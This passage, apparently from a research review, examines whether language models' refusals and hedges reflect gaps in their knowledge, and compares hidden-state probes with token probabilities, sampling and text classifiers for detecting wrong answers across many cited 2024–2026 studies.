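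Qwen's behaviour shows most clearly that a model's refusals can fail to match the gaps in its knowledge. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about recent events. It refused none of the 153 obscure older questions, though it answered 102 of them wrongly. It seems to refuse mainly when a question is about a recent date, not when it lacks the fact.

Kazei also steered Qwen along its refusal direction at the start of the reply. When the added vector was slightly shorter than the hidden state, 97% of the wrong answers tested began with typical refusal words such as "As of", but only 30% became refusals. In the rest, the model went on to answer. Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing any hidden state, had about the same effect.

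Pushing in the opposite direction turned 23 of 30 refusals into wrong answers and only two into right ones. Answers that were already right stayed right 93% of the time. So the direction controls how the reply begins but does little to reveal or erase knowledge. These tests used only 30 questions of each kind and very small models.

A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, also seems to refuse without using a separate signal of whether its answer is correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the model's hidden states just before it answered multiple-choice questions predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. After the researchers controlled for two measures of confidence, what remained of this correctness signal predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.51, which is almost chance. A model like this would refuse when its confidence was low, so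 it would still answer when it was confidently wrong.

A test with Llama 3.1 8B appears to show an even wider gap between knowledge and refusal. A probe separated 2,337 answerable questions from 1,032 unanswerable ones with 97.4% accuracy, counting both groups equally. Yet the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 27.4% of the answerable ones, so its refusals did not indicate which questions had answers.

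This is weak evidence about missing facts. The unanswerable questions included subjective and hypothetical ones, which sound different from trivia, and the test had no classifier based on wording alone for comparison, so the probe may have recognised the type of question. Discussing a hypothetical question at length can also be a good reply. A 3-billion-parameter model labelled which replies were refusals, and only 15 labels were checked by hand, so some of the disagreement could come from bad labels. Qwen's failure to refuse obscure factual questions is better evidence that the probe and the model's replies can disagree.

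### Does the recognition signal survive post-training?

If base models already have an internal signal for unfamiliar names, post-training could change how they express uncertainty without removing that signal. An assistant that no longer hedges might still contain usable information about the gaps in its knowledge. Several findings support this.

The Gemma features are the most relevant, because they came from the base model and still affected refusals in the chat model. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) identified the unit in Qwen2.5 7B most closely tied to each of 200 names. For 190 of the names, it was the same unit in the base model and the assistant. *H-Neurons* (2025) identified units associated with hallucination in assistants and found that detectors based on them also worked on the corresponding base models.

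Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared how models represent truth and refusal before and after post-training. For both the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, they computed a direction in the hidden states that separated true statements from false ones, such as statements about which country a city is in. Across six sets of statements, the base model's direction classified the post-trained model's hidden states with 93.2% average accuracy, compared with 92.7% for the post-trained model's own direction.

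Post-training changed the refusal direction much more. Removing the assistant's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%. We would expect this pattern if post-training preserved knowledge and rewrote behaviour. But the experiment didn't test refusals of questions the model couldn't answer. It is also easier for a model to recognise that a given statement is false than to notice that it is about to write a false answer.

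Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, had more control over what training rewarded. They trained small models to predict artificial sequences that depended on two hidden variables, then trained them further on decisions where only one variable mattered. After fine-tuning on example decisions, the models kept almost all the information about the other variable that was useful for predicting the next token (it was 98% as recoverable as before), but their decisions were only 15% as sensitive to that variable.

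Reinforcement learning with a sufficiently strong KL penalty also preserved the use of this information. This agrees with the formula for RLHF, in which a uniform penalty makes hedges rarer but still dependent on what the model knows. Without a KL penalty, decisions could stop depending on the information, and Li and colleagues note that most current recipes for reinforcement learning leave the penalty out. Information was almost completely erased only after a very long run with strong weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights, and only if neither the reward nor next-token prediction needed it. These artificial variables are very different from facts about people, but the experiment shows that a signal can survive training without influencing the output.

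Post-training may also determine whether a model refuses or answers by default. Kazei contrasts Qwen, which answers by default, with Claude 3.5 Haiku and suggests that training explains the difference. Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it had answered confidently and wrongly, and Kazei says the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing comparable. But Ferrando and colleagues quote a passage from the Gemma 2 report about training data meant to reduce hallucinations by encouraging refusals. The models also differ in much more than refusal training, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

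None of these experiments tracked a feature for unfamiliar names through each stage of training while also counting hedges. Tülu 3 would be a good model to test because its intermediate versions are public. If hedges became rarer after DPO but the feature still separated known from unknown names as well as before, that would be direct evidence that preference training had made the model express less doubt without weakening its ability to recognize unfamiliar names.

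## Do probes beat reading the answer?

If post-training removes hedges but leaves signs in the hidden states that the model doesn't know the answer, a probe should catch errors that a reader misses. But a probe requires graded answers and access to the model's internals, so it is worth using only if it works better than reading the wording, checking the token probabilities or comparing a few repeated answers, which are all easier.

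### Style against hidden states

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) trained classifiers on five kinds of information other than hidden states and compared each with a probe on two cybersecurity tasks. In open recall, the model reads a description of an attack technique or a software weakness and gives its catalogue code, such as CWE-79 for cross-site scripting. An answer counts as wrong only if it contains a code that doesn't exist, so a real code for the wrong weakness counts as right. The other task is a multiple-choice test. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B.

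| AUROC | Open recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Surface form, such as length and layout | 0.666 | 0.533 |
| Full text (open recall) or text of the chosen option | 0.929 | 0.530 |
| Only the codes or the letter given | 0.983 | 0.488 |
| Text of the question | 0.646 | 0.578 |
| Token probabilities and repeated answers | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Probe | 0.944 | 0.829 |

In open recall, the probe beat surface features by a wide margin. The margin was even wider on multiple choice, but Qwen usually answered those questions with a single letter, which has no style, so the surface features were things like the length of the option it had picked.

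None of the surface features counted hedges. The full-text classifier could have learned from hedges, and it did almost as well as the probe in open recall. But it could also have learned the codes, and a classifier given only the codes did better than the probe. The same invented codes appeared in both the training and test answers, so that classifier may have memorised which ones were fake.

Li and colleagues also divided the codes into five groups and tested the classifiers on one group at a time. The classifier using all five kinds of information then had an AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.832 for the probe. These figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because Li and colleagues had to redefine right and wrong answers for this test, but they suggest that much of the near-perfect performance came from repeated codes.

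### What a probe adds

A probe could do well alone and still be redundant if it detects the same errors as the token probabilities. Li and colleagues therefore combined the five kinds of information into one classifier and measured how much its AUROC rose when they added the probe's score.

| | Five kinds combined | Probe alone | Combined with probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open recall, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
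| Open recall, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| Same, with Llama's full response | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

All the gains are statistically reliable, but the ones in open recall are tiny and had little room to be larger. Qwen's combined classifier was already so accurate that even a perfect detector would have added only 0.011.

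The last two rows are the best evidence on whether reading an explanation helps detect errors. Llama typically wrote nearly 900 characters to justify its choice. When the classifier was given that text as well as the chosen option, its AUROC rose from 0.747 to 0.769, and the probe's contribution shrank by a third. The explanation therefore contained some information about errors that the other sources lacked, but the hidden states contained more.

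Someone using a chat service normally sees neither token probabilities nor repeated answers. Without them, the combined classifier for Qwen on multiple choice fell to 0.568, and adding the probe raised it to 0.825. For Llama, the figures were 0.560 and 0.782, though that test left out Llama's explanations. So a probe improves greatly on the visible text of a multiple-choice answer, but only slightly on the token probabilities. For Qwen, the token probabilities and repeated answers did slightly better alone than as part of the combined classifier, and the probe's gain over them is only 0.023.

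These classifiers learned from word patterns. A reader who knows the subject could do far better, but other readers may do little better. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, a model's own probabilities were a much better guide to whether its answers were right than the judgments of people who saw only its explanations.

### When the benchmark supplies the answers

Probes have scored much higher in some tests where the model did not write the answers itself. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, gave three small assistants true and false answers from four benchmarks and recorded their hidden states as they read them. Linear probes had an AUROC between 0.904 and 1.000, while methods based on repeated answers never exceeded 0.541.

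The comparison is uneven because the probe processed the supplied answer, while the repeated answers were generated from the question alone. Scores based on the repeated answers would therefore be about the same whether the supplied answer was true or false, which makes an AUROC near 0.5 almost inevitable. Aiersilan acknowledges that the two kinds of detector measure different things in this setup.

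Correct and false supplied answers can also differ in style. The probes scored at least 0.997 on HaluEval, where a language model was asked to write the false answers, which tend to be longer. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) measured how much of such a result the wording alone could explain. Its text-only baseline, which compares the words of the false answer with those of the correct one, reached 0.98 on HaluEval. This shows that a high score on that benchmark proves little, although a real detector couldn't use the baseline because it requires the correct answer.

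They then tested 22 detection methods on two datasets where this baseline was at chance. On HaluBench, which has questions from several fields, probes trained on labelled answers reached 0.91, while every method that used no labels was close to chance. On RAGTruth, where the answers should follow supplied documents, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The right-or-wrong labels came with the datasets, which suggests that the models were again processing other systems' answers. In that case, the HaluBench result shows that hidden states help judge a text, but not that they reveal the uncertainty of the system that wrote it.

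Testing a probe on a model's own output avoids this problem, but the probe should still be compared with a classifier given the same words. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison in models that run the same layers repeatedly, predicting whether an answer will be right before the model has stated it. Each test pair had two responses to the same question, one that ended up right and one that ended up wrong. A probe picked the right one in 74% of 73 such pairs, and a classifier that only counted words in the same 48 tokens picked it in 75%. Over all 237 pairs, the word counter scored 76% and the probe 71%.

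With so few pairs, these differences are not meaningful, and the probe had no clear advantage. Without the word counts for comparison, though, a probe at 74% would look like evidence of self-knowledge. Kazei similarly found that the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B predicted right answers barely better than the wording of the question did.

### Errors that survive rephrasing

An overall AUROC doesn't show which errors a method catches. Kim and colleagues sorted errors into three kinds by asking the model reworded versions of each question. They call an error a semantic illusion if some version produces the right answer. The name comes from an experiment in which people say Moses took two of each animal onto the ark, although they know it was Noah. If every version produces a wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation when the model never expresses doubt, and expressed uncertainty when it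 does so at least once.

They used these labels to test seven detectors based on uncertainty.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts that demand an answer** | | | |
| Share of errors | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Missed by detectors | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| **One prompt allows "I don't know"** | | | |
| Share of errors | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors | 50% | 36% | 31% |

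When the model was allowed to say "I don't know", the detectors missed about 50% of the few confabulations that remained, though this rate varied widely between detectors (the standard deviation was 33.5 points). Miss rates don't count false alarms, so a detector that flagged every answer would get a perfect score.

The paper attributes this to the detectors' reliance on signs of uncertainty, which confabulations lack. But the detectors were given only the answer to the original question, while the label depends on the answers to all versions of the question. Many answers in the "expressed uncertainty" column may therefore have contained no doubt. If so, the detectors flagged flat statements on questions where the model expressed uncertainty when answering other versions, which is more useful than spotting an "I'm not sure" that any reader could see.

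Kim and colleagues also grouped the methods by type of signal. Methods based on verbal uncertainty caught the most errors where the model expressed uncertainty and the fewest confabulations. Methods based on internal signals were the best of the uncertainty-based methods at catching confabulations.

The verbal group behind this apparently strong result for probes has only two methods. The first, by Ji and colleagues, can estimate from the hidden states how doubtful an answer will sound. The second is a trained add-on that the paper also counts as an internal signal. The comparison therefore doesn't separate reading the text from reading the internals, and it can't show what a simple hedge counter would have caught.

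The three groups do differ in how easily they can be corrected. Methods based on uncertainty fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information fixed about 20% of confabulations, as we would expect if many of them involve facts the model doesn't have.

### Hidden knowledge

A persistent error doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models contain facts that they rarely or never state. For each question, they collected many possible answers and scored every one. The measure of knowledge, K, is based on pairs of one right and one wrong answer:

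K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

K resembles an AUROC calculated within a single question, so the question's difficulty can't affect it. A model has hidden knowledge if scores from its hidden states give a higher K than any score based on its output probabilities.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The right answer is Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows three of the ways the researchers scored Gemma 2 9B's answers. The "probability of 'true'" is the probability that the model outputs "true" when asked whether the answer is correct.

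| Answer | Right? | Probability of the answer | Probability of "true" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

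The probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones. One of the right answers was "Volvo Buses", which Gemma never wrote in 1,000 attempts. But a probe that ranks answers well can still be a poor guide to whether a single answer is right. It scored "Volvo Buses" at only 0.465, so a filter that accepted anything above 0.5 would have rejected it.

The full experiment used about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. The probe's average K was 40% higher than the best output-based score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. These are relative differences, so a rise in K from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40%.

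For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to the list by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of all questions. Repeated rephrasing would probably not recover such facts either, so some of the errors that Kim and colleagues label confabulations may involve knowledge the model contains but can't produce. They describe their figure as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge for a similar reason.

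The probe gave a smaller benefit when used to choose among sampled answers. Choosing the model's most probable word at each step produced a right answer 21.2% of the time. Picking the sampled answer with the highest probability raised this to 22.3%, and picking the one the probe ranked highest raised it to 23.7%.

The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on answers labelled right or wrong, and the output-based scores were not. Gekhman and colleagues used different people and things in the training and test questions, so the probe can't have memorised the facts. It could still have learned how to weigh the available evidence, which a raw probability can't do. When Li and colleagues trained both kinds of method, the gains from hidden states were much smaller, though their tasks were different.

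*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports a similar gap for economic statistics. Linear models trained on a language model's hidden states and a few dozen known values often estimated a statistic more accurately than the language model did in its written answer, especially for less common statistics. Linear models trained only on other statistics also worked, which makes it less likely that the known values supplied the missing knowledge.

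### New subjects and other models

A probe trained on trivia may learn signs of error that are specific to trivia answers. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) trained probes for Gemma 3 12B on two of three datasets (trivia, school mathematics and medical exams) and tested them on the third. They used ordinary linear probes and a version that also learns a few extra input vectors, which the model processes along with the text.

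| AUROC on the dataset left out | Linear probe | With learned input vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| Medical exams | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| School mathematics | 0.568 | 0.516 |

Most of these scores are close to chance. For comparison, linear probes trained and tested on trivia scored between 0.755 and 0.766 for three Qwen3 models.

This is a hard test because the three datasets differ in format as well as subject. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) had earlier found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that probes carry over between similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual question, but not between very different ones. According to Li and colleagues, those probes also generalised little better than a method based on output probabilities. Poor transfer may also explain why the probe that Wen and colleagues borrowed from work on deliberate deception failed on misleading programs.

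Some probes still work on a new set of questions. Kazei trained a probe for Llama 3.2 3B on one set of factual questions and applied it unchanged to another. Across three datasets, it kept an average of about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. Probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B failed the same test, so whether a probe can be reused seems to depend on the model as well as the subject.

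Mrykhin and Malykh also used one model's hidden states to check another model's trivia answers. Each detector generally did best on answers from the model it was built on. But for any given set of answers, the best detector was usually the one built on Qwen3-32B, the largest model, even when a smaller model had written the answers.

A probe on a larger model's hidden states can judge another model's answers well because the larger model has learned more facts and can recognise a false answer. If probes detected only the writing model's own uncertainty, a different model's hidden states should be a poor substitute. Some of a probe's accuracy may therefore come from checking the answer against facts the model has learned, rather than from uncertainty that arose during writing.

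Researchers can rule out such checking by giving the probe the hidden state from before the model begins its answer. Mrykhin and Malykh's improved probe still worked at that point. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, it beat a linear probe that had processed the finished answer. This is better evidence of a warning inside the model, but the probe could also have learned which questions tend to be hard.

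### The first token

Token probabilities are the probe's cheapest serious competitor. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, used only the first meaningful token of the answer, skipping spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". They took the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculated the entropy H. The confidence score is

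1 − H / ln 100

If the model puts all its probability on one token, H is 0 and the score is 1. If it splits the probability evenly between two tokens, H is ln 2 and the score is 0.85. With four equally likely tokens, the score is 0.70. The score is therefore useful for ranking answers, but it doesn't estimate how often they are right.

They tested it on three assistants, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. "Agreement in meaning" is the share of ten more answers that mean the same as the original.

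| Average AUROC | PopQA | TriviaQA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Stated confidence | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

The first token detected errors at least as well as ten extra answers did, with about one eleventh of the computation needed to generate them. Its lead over agreement in meaning among the answers was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so it is safer to treat the two methods as equal. Combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, which suggests that they mostly detect the same errors.

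Gabriel and Wang didn't include a probe, so their results can only be compared roughly with those of Mrykhin and Malykh, who used different models and grading. On TriviaQA, the first token in Gabriel and Wang's tests had an AUROC between 0.727 and 0.794. That is about the same as the linear probes of Mrykhin and Malykh, whose improved probe reached 0.868 with Qwen3-32B. The comparison gives no reason to think that an ordinary linear probe is much better than the first token on short factual questions.

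The study also tests, in a small way, whether an uncertain first token makes a model write more. Answers with lower first-token confidence were slightly longer, but length accounted for at most 6.5% of the variation in confidence. On PopQA, the relationship almost vanished once Gabriel and Wang controlled for whether the answer was right. An uncertain start therefore can't explain much of the variation in these models' answer lengths.

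A first-token score can't flag a wrong answer if the model gives the first token a high probability. Long answers are also a problem, because the first token may have nothing to do with a claim made three sentences later. A probe can read the hidden state at any point in the text, so it is more promising for long answers.

Running a probe takes little time. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, extracting the hidden states took about 10 milliseconds per prompt, and a single-layer probe added 111 milliseconds, compared with 2 milliseconds for a classifier based only on token probabilities. Preparing a probe takes more work. Mrykhin and Malykh trained their trivia probes on 10,000 graded answers, and the improved version took 85 minutes of computing for Qwen3-8B and about 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on mathematics.

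Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained semantic entropy probes without grading answers as right or wrong. The probes were trained to predict how much a model's repeated answers would vary in meaning. Once trained, a probe requires only one pass through the model instead of repeated sampling. But when Ji and colleagues replaced sampling with estimates from the hidden state, Llama 3.1 8B's errors became harder to detect on two of three datasets.

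In *PARALLAX*, semantic entropy probes performed close to chance, but the test may not have been fair. The probes predict how much the model's own answers vary, which is weak evidence of whether another system's text is correct. Like semantic entropy itself, they would also miss errors that the model makes consistently.

### Larger models and preference training

Probes need access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can test them only on open-weight models. The largest model in these comparisons has 72 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 10 billion. Within that range, size has no consistent effect. From Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-32B, the AUROC of Mrykhin and Malykh's linear probe stayed at about 0.76 on trivia, fell from 0.821 to 0.704 on school mathematics, and rose from 0.514 to 0.737 on medical exams.

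Hidden knowledge may be less common in larger models. Gekhman and colleagues found a gap of 12.5% for Qwen3-32B, lower than for any of the three smaller models they tested. But they sampled only 200 answers per question for Qwen3-32B, instead of 1,000. The gap was also almost as small for Llama 3 8B, so size may not be the reason.

It is harder to say whether preference training makes probes more useful. Li and colleagues, Gekhman and colleagues, and Gabriel and Wang all tested finished assistants, so their results can't show the gap between text and hidden states before preference training. Some evidence from other studies suggests that hidden states still carry a signal of correctness afterwards. In Huang and colleagues' post-trained models, the logit lens did not reveal early on which answers would be wrong but nearly certain, though trained probes could still partly separate right answers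 from wrong ones. The direction that Du and colleagues used to separate true from false statements also worked almost equally well before and after post-training.

A fair test would train a probe and a text classifier on the same questions for a base model and for the assistant built from it. If preference training removes signs of doubt only from the wording, the text classifier should be less accurate for the assistant than for the base model, while the probe should be about as accurate for both. If both are less accurate for the assistant, training has affected more than the wording.

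The differences between finished assistants might also come from training. Llama had the smallest gap in hidden knowledge of the three small assistants, mainly because it was good at judging whether a proposed answer was true. Llama 3's refusal training could have taught it to use more of its internal signal. Gekhman and colleagues note that the models also differ in training data and architecture, and they did not test which of these was responsible.
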